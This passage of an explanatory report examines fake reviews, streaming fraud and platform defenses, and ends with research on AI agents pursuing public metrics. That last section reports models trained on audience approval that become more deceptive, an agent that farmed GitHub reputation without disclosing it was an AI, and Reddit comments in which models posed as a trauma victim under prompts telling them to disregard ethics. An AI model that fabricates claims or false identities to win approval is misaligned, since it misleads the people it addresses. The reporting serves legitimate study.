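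Honest people also have trouble clearing themselves. Musicians see total plays but not the accounts behind them, so they can't show that the listeners were real. A promoter can also buy fake plays or installs without the client's knowledge, and a platform that correctly flags them may then wrongly blame the artist or developer.

Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts in 2025 over concerns about fraud. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, 1,930 developers lost access to the store by mistake. Apple did not report how many terminations it reversed, so its error rate could be much lower or higher.

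### The American rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, adopted a rule on reviews and testimonials in 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six practices that it prohibits:

- writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist, never used the product or misrepresent their experience
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative
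- posting reviews by managers, employees or their relatives without disclosing the connection
- running a supposedly independent review site that covers the company's own products
- suppressing bad reviews through intimidation, or while implying that the published ones are complete
- buying or selling fake followers, likes, views and similar signs of popularity

The rule took effect on October 21, 2024. It lets the FTC seek civil penalties directly in federal court. The law firm KJK (2026) puts the maximum at $53,088 per violation. If a court counted every fake review as a violation, 1,000 of them could in theory cost a company about $53 million.

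For more than a year, the FTC made little visible use of the rule. On December 22, 2025, it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Consumer complaints and the companies' own submissions had prompted the letters. Some of the conduct was fairly ordinary, such as paying employees to ask friends and family for five-star reviews.

At about the same time, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order that had banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates customer reviews. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, calls the decision "exceptionally rare". According to the legal news site Mondaq, the FTC concluded that its original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. There is a case for pursuing the people who post fake reviews instead, since a tool that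 writes reviews also has honest uses, but one toolmaker is easier to find than thousands of customers.

Enforcement of the rule picked up in 2026. In April, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews by its own employees. It also alleged that bots posing as real people had commented on the company's social media pages. The FTC's final order sets a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two founders have to pay only $750,000 because they could not afford the rest. The case also covered unproven health claims, so it is impossible to tell how much of the money was for the reviews.

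In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair businesses that did not exist. Inside Privacy reports that the owner, employees and relatives are accused of writing and buying five-star reviews for these businesses. The complaint seeks civil penalties under the rule.

In November, the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay the largest sum, $100 million, to compensate consumers. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the FTC had accused the company of misleading customers about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton. The order prohibits Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability, and here too the payment covers much more than reviews.

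### British enforcement

The United Kingdom banned fake reviews and undisclosed paid reviews in April 2025. Its consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can decide whether a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The law also requires businesses that publish reviews to prevent fakes. According to the law firm Cripps' *Fake reviews* (2026), a business may be liable for fake reviews posted by others without its knowledge. This gives review sites a reason to look for fakes, but also a reason to tolerate false positives, since deleting an honest review carries less legal risk than leaving up a fake one.

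The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* announced five investigations in March 2026. They concern whether the review service Feefo and the car marketplace Autotrader left out one-star reviews, whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews, whether Just Eat's system inflated restaurants' ratings, and whether Pasta Evangelists offered discounts for five-star reviews. None of these allegations involves bots, and two concern the platform's own handling of the score, which a bot filter would not correct.

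All five cases were still open in mid-October, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), a progress report by the CMA's head of consumer protection. The CMA had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April, but the seven cases it had settled were about pricing.

The CMA has also obtained formal promises from Google and Amazon to improve their systems for finding fake reviews. Google's, from January 2025, include sanctions for businesses that benefit from fakes, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). A company that breaks such a promise can be fined up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. Sanctions on businesses matter because if fake reviews are only deleted, the buyer loses only the money it paid for them.

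### Whether punishment deters

Nobody has yet measured how much either country's law has reduced fake reviews. The closest evidence comes from the CMA, which checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54. It reports that 90% of the recipients made changes. This suggests that letters can influence established businesses with a reputation to protect, but it doesn't show whether those firms then published fewer fake reviews, or how many would have changed anyway.

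According to Mondaq, the FTC likewise says that companies usually comply after a warning letter, and calls such letters "the most rapid and effective means to address the problem". The FTC has not published figures to support this.

Large fines may have little effect because few sellers are penalized. If a seller gains $20,000 from fake reviews and would have to pay $750,000 if caught, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the chance of paying is above 2.7%. He and colleagues found about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought reviews on a single marketplace in nine months. Reaching 2.7% would have required penalizing sellers for about 40 of those products, far more than the handful of cases the FTC has announced. Raising the maximum fine would not help much either, because TruHeight could afford less than a fifth of its judgment. A prison sentence like Michael Smith's does not depend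 on what the offender can afford, but such sentences are rare.

The American cases also targeted businesses that used fake reviews, even though the rule covers review sellers too. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), an October report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, found that markets in fake Amazon and Google Maps reviews still "operate in plain sight", often on Facebook. Specialized websites also coordinate people or bots to post fake reviews. One broker can supply many businesses, so closing it could prevent more fakes than fining one of its customers, unless the customers quickly find another broker.

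These markets might have grown faster without the laws, so their survival doesn't prove that the laws have failed. Prices would be a better guide, because brokers should charge more for a review if enforcement makes the work riskier. They should also recruit less openly. Researchers could compare prices and recruiting posts before and after a major case, both for sellers in the country that brought the case and for sellers elsewhere.

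There is better evidence that operators respond when they stop getting paid. Epic says bot visits to the two Michigan men's Fortnite islands dropped after it withheld the men's payments, months before it sued them. A platform can withhold payments within one payment cycle, whereas Smith was sentenced more than eight years after his first warning.

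## Changing what is counted, who may take part and how it pays

Withholding a payment works only if the platform recognizes the fake activity in time. A platform can also change its rules so that fake activity earns little even if undetected. The mildest change is to keep the count but alter the payment formula. Stronger changes make the counted action more expensive or restrict who can earn from it, and the most drastic is to remove the ranking.

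### Dividing each subscriber's fee separately

*User-centric* payment divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played. This removes the advantage that bots get from constant playing in a pro rata pool.

Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each and the service puts 70% into royalties, so there is $14 to share. One is a person who plays 10 songs in the month, and the other is a bot that plays 990, all by its operator's artist. Under pro rata payment, the bot's artist receives 99% of the $14, or $13.86, and the operator makes $3.86 on a $10 subscription. Under user-centric payment, the artist receives the royalty part of the bot's fee, or $7, and the operator loses $3.

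The bot's gain under pro rata is modest here because there is only one other subscriber to take money from. With 1,000 human subscribers who each play 10 songs, the bot's artist would receive about $631 under pro rata, but still $7 under user-centric payment.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, call a payment rule click-fraud-proof if one user who changes how often they play an artist can never change any artist's payment by more than that user's fee. They give a general proof that user-centric payment meets this condition and pro rata payment does not.

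The protection depends on the operator paying full price. An operator who runs a bot on a stolen account or a free trial pays no subscription fee, so whatever the bot earns is profit. User-centric payment also doesn't change the play count, so an operator who wants a chart position can still buy one. And it does little against mass-produced content, because real people play it. If someone falls asleep to machine-made rain sounds every night, the uploader can still collect up to $7 of that person's fee.

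*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) defends pro rata, arguing that its weakness can be overcome, and also analyzes formulas that mix pro rata with user-centric payment. In the example with 1,000 people, a mixture would have to be almost entirely user-centric to work by itself. Even 1% pro rata would pay the bot's artist about $13.24, more than the subscription costs. A service that keeps a larger pro rata share therefore needs other protection, such as a good detector or a limit on how much one account can count.

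### What a fraud-proof formula gives up

Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, started from the Smith case and set out three conditions for a payment rule. They assumed that all subscribers pay the same fee and that the rule treats every user and artist alike, since a platform cannot reliably tell which are fake.

- **Fraud-proofness.** Adding fake subscribers never raises the payment to any group of artists by more than those subscribers' fees.
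- **Bribery-proofness.** Changing what existing subscribers play never raises the payment to any group of artists by more than those subscribers' fees. This covers operators who pay real people to stream.
- **Sybil-proofness.** Artists cannot earn more by splitting into several names or merging into one.

Pro rata is Sybil-proof but fails the other two conditions. Consistent with this, Smith's thousands of invented artists hid his bots but did not raise the royalty on any stream. User-centric payment meets all three conditions. A variant that divides each subscriber's fee equally among the artists they played resists fraud and bribery but not splitting. If a listener plays three artists, each gets a third. If one of them releases some songs under a second name and the listener plays songs under both names, that artist gets two of four shares, or half the fee.

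Ghosh and colleagues also proved that fraud is hard to find under pro rata. Deciding from play counts alone whether a small group of artists could be hiding more than a certain profit from fake users is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This result concerns the worst case, and a platform that can also see devices and payment cards can detect fraud more easily.

Fraud-resistant payment rules, however, pay much more for some streams than for others. Under user-centric payment, someone who plays one song in a month gives it the whole $7, while someone who plays 1,000 gives each 0.7 cents. Ghosh and colleagues proved that no rule can avoid such gaps and still be fraud-proof or bribery-proof. If a rule kept every artist's pay per stream within a fixed ratio of every other's, a bot that played enough songs would earn more than its fee.

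The proposed rule, ScaledUserProp, is meant to narrow the gaps. Every stream is worth the same amount, *γ*, until a subscriber's streams have used up their fee. After that, the fee is divided among all the subscriber's streams. A subscriber with *T* streams therefore contributes the smaller of *γT* and the full fee, and the platform sets *γ* so that the contributions add up to the royalty pool. In effect, the platform takes its cut mostly from subscribers who listen little.

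In the example with two subscribers, the bot uses up its $10, which leaves $4 for the person's 10 songs.

| Rule | Bot's artist | Person's artists | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | $13.86 | $0.14 | $3.86 |
| User-centric | $7.00 | $7.00 | −$3.00 |
| ScaledUserProp | $10.00 | $4.00 | $0 |

ScaledUserProp only just meets the fraud condition here, because the operator gets the whole subscription back. The 990 plays, and any chart position they bring, therefore take only the effort of running the bot. User-centric payment would at least make the operator pay $3 for them.

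Ghosh and colleagues compared the rules on the listening histories of about 583,000 people, covering 27 billion plays. ScaledUserProp gave the most even pay per stream of the fraud-proof rules, unless the platform passed on nearly all of its revenue. The equal split gave the least even pay. They did not add bots to the data, so the experiments tested only fairness, and the evidence that the rules resist fraud comes from the proofs.

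### Caps, thresholds and fines

Deezer has kept a shared pool but limits each account's influence on it. It counts at most 1,000 streams per user per month, compared with an average of 600. When an account exceeds the cap, each of its plays counts as a fraction of a stream (Complete Music Update, 2025). At 2,000 plays, each would count as half.

If $7 of each $10 subscription goes into the pool, an average stream is worth about 1.17 cents. An account that played 636 songs a day, like Smith's bots, would earn $223 a month without a cap and $11.67 with one. The cap removes over 99% of the profit but leaves $1.67 after the $10 subscription. To remove all the profit, Deezer would have to lower the cap to about 857 streams, which would affect more of its keenest listeners and the artists they play. This calculation is rough because the average may include plays above the cap. Deezer says the cap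 discourages fraud but gives no figures for fraud before and after it.

Spotify's best-known change is that a track needs at least 1,000 streams a year to qualify for payment. CREATe's *Rethinking Royalties* (2023), a collection of academic comments, describes this as part of a wider package covering low-streaming acts, non-music tracks and fraud. Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* says a track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which the company keeps secret. This second minimum stops a musician from qualifying by looping a song on one account, but it is a much smaller obstacle for an operator with a thousand accounts.

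The threshold works better against bulk uploads that attract a few real plays each. Ten thousand tracks with 500 plays each now earn nothing, whereas they would once have earned about $16,500 a year at a third of a cent per stream.

Honest musicians with small audiences lose money in the same way. In *Spotify Responds*, Tony van Veen, who runs the disc manufacturer Disc Makers, estimated the total for 2024 at $46.9 million. He used industry data showing that 175.5 million of Spotify's 202.2 million tracks, or 87%, had fewer than 1,000 streams. By assuming an average number of plays for tracks at different levels of popularity, he calculated that 14.2 billion streams went unpaid.

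Spotify disputed some of his figures for popular songs, but its own numbers lead to nearly the same total. It said tracks below the threshold account for about 0.5% of streams and the royalty pool exceeded $10 billion, which puts those tracks' share at about $50 million. He and Spotify disagree mainly about whether that money would have reached anyone. Spotify says these tracks earned an average of two cents a month each, while distributors usually require a balance of $2 to $50 before a musician can withdraw it.

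That argument is stronger for a single track than for a catalogue. A musician with 40 songs that each get 900 streams a year has 36,000 plays, worth about $119 at van Veen's rate, and now receives nothing for them. The musicians who benefit gain only about 0.5%, or $5 on every $1,000.

Loudest's *Spotify’s 1,000-Stream Threshold Faces Criticism From Southeast European Indie Labels* reports a Bulgarian trade association's survey of 71 independent labels and artists. Of these, 85% said their revenue had fallen since the change, and 65% called the effect significant. Spotify objected that the sample was small. The survey also had no comparison group, and labels that had lost money had more reason to answer. Some respondents worried that machine-made tracks could reach 1,000 streams more easily than tracks by niche human artists, which is plausible if the people uploading machine-made tracks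 also use bots to stream them.

Since 2024, Spotify has also charged distributors and labels a penalty for each track with flagrant artificial streaming. The distributor FUGA puts the charge at €10 per track per month. This makes it expensive to spread fake plays over a large catalogue. An operator with 5,000 songs would owe €5,000 if Spotify flagged a tenth of them in a month. Distributors also have a reason to vet their clients, since they get the bill first.

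The fine can fall on artists who had no part in the fraud. According to Digdis' *Artificial streaming on Spotify*, it applies when more than 90% of a track's streams in a month are artificial. Obscure artists are by far the most exposed, because a song with 100 real plays passes that threshold after just over 900 fake ones, while a song with 100,000 real plays would need more than 900,000. EmuBands' *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines* describes cases in which bots streamed playlists that included songs by genuine artists, who knew nothing about it. EmuBands passes the €10 fine on to its clients, who would need more than 3,000 streams to earn it back.

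Some artists have lost more than €10. *"How Could This Happen?"* (Varvaris, 2024) reports that numerous independent Australian musicians had music removed from Spotify because their songs had appeared on a fraudulent playlist, though they said they did not know how the songs got there. There is no public before-and-after measurement of artificial streaming to weigh against these losses.

### Making people buy before they rate

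Some of the best evidence for any rule change comes from hotel reviews. Only customers who had booked a hotel through Expedia could review it there, while anyone could post a review on TripAdvisor. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared the same hotels on both sites.

A simple comparison would prove little, because the two sites might attract different travelers. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap between the sites was larger for hotels with more to gain from cheating. They argued that an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels has the most to gain, and that a branded chain hotel has less to gain, particularly if its owner has many hotels.

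Suppose an independent hotel gets five stars in 30% of its Expedia reviews and 38% of its TripAdvisor reviews, while a chain hotel gets five stars in 35% and 37%. If TripAdvisor's users are more generous, that could explain a gap of two percentage points at both hotels, but not so easily the other six points at the independent one.

Mayzlin and colleagues found that hotels with a strong incentive to cheat had more positive reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia, and that their neighbors had more negative ones. The result for neighbors is especially persuasive. A hotel's guests might differ between the sites for innocent reasons, but it is harder to explain why the hotel next door would receive more complaints on TripAdvisor, where anyone can post.

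The study only infers fake reviews from patterns and does not identify individual ones. It also compares two sites whose rules had always differed, so it does not show what would happen if one of them changed its rules.

A purchase requirement should deter fake reviews attacking a competitor more than fake reviews praising one's own business. If rooms cost $100, a hotel owner would have to pay a competitor $100 to post a bad review of its hotel. To praise their own hotel, they could book a room there and get most of the money back. If the site took 15%, the review would cost $15 plus whatever the room could otherwise have earned. Amazon sellers did much the same when they refunded reviewers' purchases. In the earlier example, the requirement raised their cost to about $19 a review, which was too little to stop them.

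Honest customers also lose something, because a guest who booked by telephone cannot warn others on a site that accepts only its own bookings.

### Deciding which work can earn money

Purchase requirements and payment formulas do little about mass-produced videos that real people watch. To exclude those, a platform has to judge the videos themselves. On July 15, 2025, YouTube changed the name of its "repetitious content" rule to "inauthentic content" and made explicit that it covers mass production. YouTube bars a channel from earning money if its videos seem to come from a template and differ only slightly. A channel can use the same introduction on every video as long as the substance varies. AI-generated videos can earn money if the creator adds an original perspective.

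YouTube applies the rule to whole channels, so a creator can lose the income from good videos because of bad ones. It does this because reviewing every video would be impractical. People upload more than 20 million videos every day, and spending one minute on each would take over 40,000 eight-hour shifts. Reviewers instead look at a channel's main theme and at samples such as its newest and most viewed videos.

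In July 2026, YouTube renamed the rule again, to "generic or repetitive content". Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) reports that the new guidance lists two other kinds of ineligible video: "unsatisfying or off-putting" material, such as a series that keeps putting animals in exaggerated danger, and videos in which AI characters pose as human experts on subjects such as health or money.

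TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) describes this as a stricter policy, but a YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the rules had not changed. YouTube said the same about the ban on mass-produced videos in 2025. If the rules did not change, any effect must have come from clearer wording or firmer enforcement. Neither announcement gave the number of channels that had lost their income or evidence that viewers then saw fewer such videos.

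Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, gave a reason beyond view counts, saying viewers had told the company they found emotionally manipulative videos off-putting and did not want to return to the channel, or perhaps even to YouTube. Publishing the return rates would help show whether these videos harm viewers or merely annoy critics.

Meta had announced a similar policy for Facebook in July 2025. Facebook stops paying accounts that repeatedly repost other people's material and shows their future posts to fewer people. Tubefilter's *The fight against “unoriginal” content (including AI slop) is coming to Facebook* (2025) reports that Meta had already penalized 500,000 accounts for spam that year and removed 10 million profiles that impersonated well-known creators. Those actions came before the new rule, so they are not evidence of whether it worked. Meanwhile, more than 30,000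 people had signed a petition about accounts that Meta had closed by mistake. X has also replaced its old revenue sharing with a fund that pays only for original posts and requires a paid subscription, which makes each extra account more expensive. X has not published a comparison of posts under the two programs.

Amazon limits quantity instead of judging quality. Since September 2023, it has let self-publishing authors upload no more than three new titles a day. That is still 1,095 a year, far more than anyone could write unaided, so the cap affects only extreme cases. A similar cap would have seriously hindered a scheme like Smith's, though, because one account uploading three songs a day would need about 183 years to reach 200,000. An operator could open more accounts, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the platform checks who owns them. Amazon has not shown whether the limit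 improved what readers find.

### One account per person

Caps on streams and uploads, like most voting rules, rest on the assumption that one person cannot easily obtain many accounts. *Proof of personhood* is meant to make that true by giving each person a single digital credential. Some schemes rely on government documents. World, formerly called Worldcoin, photographs people's irises and checks that the pattern has not appeared before. Others ask everyone to take a test or attend a meeting at the same time, because nobody can be in two places at once. Douceur considered such simultaneous testing unrealistic for an open computer network.

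A credential need not reveal its holder's name. In a well-designed scheme, the holder gives a website a mathematical proof that they have a valid credential, along with a code that is always the same on that site but different on every other. The site can refuse the same person a second account, but two sites cannot use the codes to tell that they have the same visitor.

Proof of personhood, if it works, stops a Sybil attack in which software invents the participants. With one vote per owner, Moltbook would have had about 17,000 voters instead of 1.5 million. Proof of personhood does not stop mass-produced content, since one verified person can upload a million songs. It also does not stop automated performance, such as a real person with one chess account cheating by using an engine.

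Requiring a real person's credential for each account also fails if people rent theirs out. The cost of an account, *c*, in the profit condition then becomes the rent. Smith expected about $95 a month from each bot account, so he could have rented a real person's credential for $20 a month and still made a large profit. The alleged Fortnite scheme earned perhaps $2.50 per account in total, so even a small rent would have made it unprofitable. Fifty votes at $5 each would cost $250, which may be cheap for someone spreading malware. Rents will probably be lowest in poor countries, where a few dollars a month matter more.

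Many manipulators already use real people, who can pass an iris scan. One search-rank company, for example, reportedly organized 15,000 human reviewers.

The privacy objections are also serious. Someone whose iris data is stolen cannot change their irises as they could a password. Kenya suspended Worldcoin's sign-ups in August 2023 over concerns about how it handled personal data, and Spain's data-protection agency ordered a temporary halt in March 2024. A document-based scheme excludes people without documents and, depending on its design, might let the issuer learn which sites people join. No large platform has published a test showing whether requiring such a credential reduced manipulation of its rankings or how many honest users left as a result.

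### Taking the ranking down

Removing a ranking also removes the incentive to cheat at it. Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles, dropped its global leaderboard in 2025 after ten years. The board had ranked people by how quickly they solved each puzzle. Eric Wastl, who runs the event, writes that he removed it because it caused stress for him and many users, some people attacked the site by flooding it with traffic, and slower solvers wrongly concluded they were worse programmers. He does not list AI among his reasons, though he advises people not to solve the puzzles with it, comparing this to sending a friend to the gym on your behalf.

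Private leaderboards remain, and each group sets its own rules on AI. This is easier among people who know one another and have little to gain from cheating. Advent of Code (2026) confirms that the global ranking has not returned.

Many people still took part without the leaderboard. Advent of Code (2025) counted 169,089 users who had finished both parts of the first puzzle and 21,011 who had finished both parts of the last. These numbers don't show whether removing the leaderboard attracted or discouraged people. Wastl also shortened the event that year, so even a comparison with 2024 would mix the effects of the two changes.

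X ended a reward that other companies were paying for posts on its site. InfoFi apps paid users in cryptocurrency for posting about crypto projects, and Kaito, one of the best known, ranked these users on leaderboards. On January 15, 2026, X revoked the apps' access to its data. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, who predicted that the site would improve "once the bots realize they’re not getting paid anymore". Kaito closed its paid leaderboards the same day and announced a more traditional marketing service.

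Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, said the company had spent a year trying tighter eligibility, higher thresholds and filters, but that spam had largely remained across the wider crypto community. He attributed part of the problem to competitors with looser rules or none. If he is right, no single app could have fixed the problem, because spammers needed only one app that would pay them.

Spirkovski reports in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* that bots produced 7.75 million crypto posts on January 9, a rise of 1,224%, which implies a normal level of about 585,000 a day. The figure covers a single day, nearly a week before the ban. A matching count from the weeks after the ban would make Bier's prediction easy to check, but there is none.

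Digg, a revived news site where users voted on links, gave up on its votes in March 2026, a few months after opening to the public. Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'* reports that spammers had found the site within hours of its launch. According to Pulse 2.0's *Digg*, chief executive Justin Mezzell said that banning tens of thousands of accounts and using both the company's own tools and outside vendors had not been enough.

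Bots were probably not the only cause. Daily Dot reports that Digg's leaders also said they had not found the right product-market fit, meaning too few people wanted what they had built. A new site is especially vulnerable to bots because it has few real votes to outweigh the fake ones and little history for judging accounts.

Digg returned in May as a news aggregator, starting with stories about AI. disassociated's *Social news aggregator digg returns as AI and social media news aggregator* (2026) quotes the site's new pitch, which stresses the value of "the people who can sort signal" from noise. That suggests Digg will rely more on selected people than on open voting. Tech Edition's *Digg returns with a new focus on AI news aggregation* notes that the announcement did not explain how the site would keep bots out this time.

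### How the defenses compare

Only withdrawal deals with automated performance, and most of the other defenses address just one kind of capture.

| Defense | Capture it addresses | Evidence | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-centric payment | Fake audience, when the operator wants royalties | Mathematical proofs | Very unequal pay per stream |
| Cap on streams per account | Fake audience | Arithmetic; no fraud figures | Artists with devoted fans earn less |
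| Minimum number of streams | Mass-produced content with tiny audiences | Moves about $50 million a year; effect on fraud unknown | Small artists lose income |
| Fine per track | Fake audience spread over many songs | No measured outcome | Can hit innocent artists, especially obscure ones |
| Purchase requirement | Fake audience | Comparison of hotel reviews on two sites | Silences customers who bought elsewhere |
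| Rules on eligible content | Mass-produced content | Counts of penalties, not outcomes | Wrongly penalized creators |
| Upload cap | Mass-produced content; fake audience spread over many items | No measured outcome | May delay honest publishers with large catalogues |
| Proof of personhood | Fake audience | Sound in theory; no large published test | Privacy risks, exclusion and rented credentials |
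| Withdrawing the ranking or reward | All three | Ends the incentive; effect on spam or participation not measured | Honest participants lose recognition or income |

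## What AI agents do when told to raise a public number

Michael Smith chose to spread fake streams over thousands of songs, and his scripts only played the songs. An AI system whose goal is the number itself can also choose the method. Researchers have studied such systems in simulated markets, on live websites and in tests with a deliberate loophole.

### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles.

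For each item, the model produced two versions. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people, each with a different biography, who commented on both versions and picked one. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. The other method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

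The models had instructions to stay truthful. But when an exaggerated pitch won, training made exaggeration more likely, whether or not the model planned to deceive. The simulated audience had much the same role as the reward models that Gao and colleagues overoptimized.

GPT-4o then checked each message against its source. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference.

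| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model won and misled more often. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

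Some of the paper's best-known figures combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two versions of Llama that were trained differently. The version with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in deception. The election figures pair Llama's gain with Qwen's disinformation. The social media figures both come from Qwen, which gained 7.5 points while its disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table.

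Calling these choices "sales" is also an overstatement, because each simulated shopper had to choose one of the two pitches. A seller could win a larger share of the choices but could not increase the total. If two rival sellers trained their models equally well, neither would gain customers, and both might mislead more.

### What the simulation leaves open

El and Zou tested one of their results on real people. Participants compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The figure for simulated shoppers was 55.9%, so they predicted first impressions well in this task. But the participants never received the products. Real customers can return a disappointing purchase or leave a one-star review, and El and Zou acknowledge that people who penalize false claims might reduce the effect.

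Changing the simulated audience also changed the result. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell by about 6%.

Some of the increases in deception are tiny. Llama's rise from 2.3% to 2.6% in sales is about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. The reported margins of error come from running the checker three times, so they don't show whether repeating the training would give the same result. Human reviewers read 20 messages in each category and agreed with the checker on 18, except for unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

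The checker also flagged details that weren't in the source. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description neither confirmed nor ruled out. One post gave a death toll of 80 when the article reported at least 78. A separate measure, populist rhetoric, rose for both models, but a populist statement isn't necessarily false.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that training a small model on approval can make it fabricate more, though it is a poor guide to the size of the increase. It does not show how today's far larger models would respond.

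### Asking for readers and donations

In the AI Village, the organization AI Digest gives agents from several companies their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal, and lets the public watch. *My pitch for the AI Village*, an essay by one of the project's donors, says that four agents in the first season had the goal of choosing a charity and raising as much money for it as they could, and that they raised about $2,000.

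In autumn 2025, the agents had to create a popular daily puzzle game. AI Digest reports that they spent most of their first 11 days on bugs and login problems. They promoted the game mainly by sending more than 120 emails. When they later had to start blogs on Substack, most immediately ran into CAPTCHAs and other sign-in checks, but seven had published a post within about 40 minutes, according to AI Digest. A language model wrote both summaries, which carry a warning about possible inaccuracies.

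In 2026, the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum and identified itself as an AI in its first sentence. On day 371 of the project, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported a confirmed total of $115 from three supporters and linked to a public tally. The agents published this small total even though a false, larger one might have made the campaign look more popular.

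The agents reported a disappointing number honestly in that case, but their messages were not always reliable. In November 2025, Tekofsky and Binksmith's blog *AI Village* published a post about "errors, hallucinations, and lies" in the project. The 2025 agents also spent so much time on technical problems that their trials are little evidence of what a more capable agent would do once ordinary promotion stopped working.

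### A reputation built from real code

People were padding their GitHub records before AI agents could do it. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) describes users who inflated their status by interacting with discussions and code changes that were already closed. This added activity to their profiles without improving the software.

In early 2026, an AI agent called Kai Gritun built a track record by contributing working code. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the agent opened more than 100 pull requests (proposed code changes) in two weeks. Maintainers accepted some of them into major projects, including Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn. The agent did not tell the maintainers it was an AI.

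The agent was more open about being an AI when looking for work. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) describes an email to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for the security company Socket. In it, the agent introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent", cited its accepted contributions to OpenClaw, and advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw.

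Socket calls this reputation farming and warns that an attacker could use the same method to gain a project's trust before slipping in harmful code. The agent's known contributions were harmless and had passed human review, so the projects benefited. The case resembles XBOW's rise on HackerOne more than a purchase of fake stars, because the agent earned its record. But the record was no longer evidence that a person had put in weeks of effort and had a reputation to lose. It is unclear whether the agent or its owner chose this strategy.

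### Persuasion awards on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to compete for deltas. They assigned each post at random to one of three treatments:

- **Generic.** The model saw only the post.
- **Personalized.** The model also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts.
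- **Community-aligned.** The researchers used a model trained on comments that had already earned deltas.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives success rates of 18% for personalized comments, which put the AI in the 99th percentile of human users, and 17% for generic ones. According to iAfrica, a draft of the findings described the AI comments as three to six times as persuasive as human ones. If six times corresponds to 18%, the human rate was about 3%, and the community-aligned model, which was trained directly on award-winning comments, had a rate of about 9%, which appears to be the lowest of the three AI approaches.

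The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a raw success rate of only 7.7%. The draft's rates of 18%, 17% and 9% would average almost 15% across three groups of similar size, so they must exclude many comments or use a different definition of success. The comparison with people was also not randomized, since human users choose which posts to answer.

The models also claimed experiences they could not have had. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* mentions models posing as a trauma victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A poster who awarded a delta to one of these characters may have been persuaded by the false testimony rather than the argument, and none of the three treatments separated the effects of testimony and argument.

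The models wrote the false identities, but the researchers encouraged and approved them. In their prompts, the researchers falsely said that the users had consented and told the models to disregard ethical concerns. A researcher also reviewed every comment before it was posted.

The most serious objection is that the forum's users never agreed to take part. Its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The university later said the researchers would not publish the results and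 its ethics committee would review studies more strictly.

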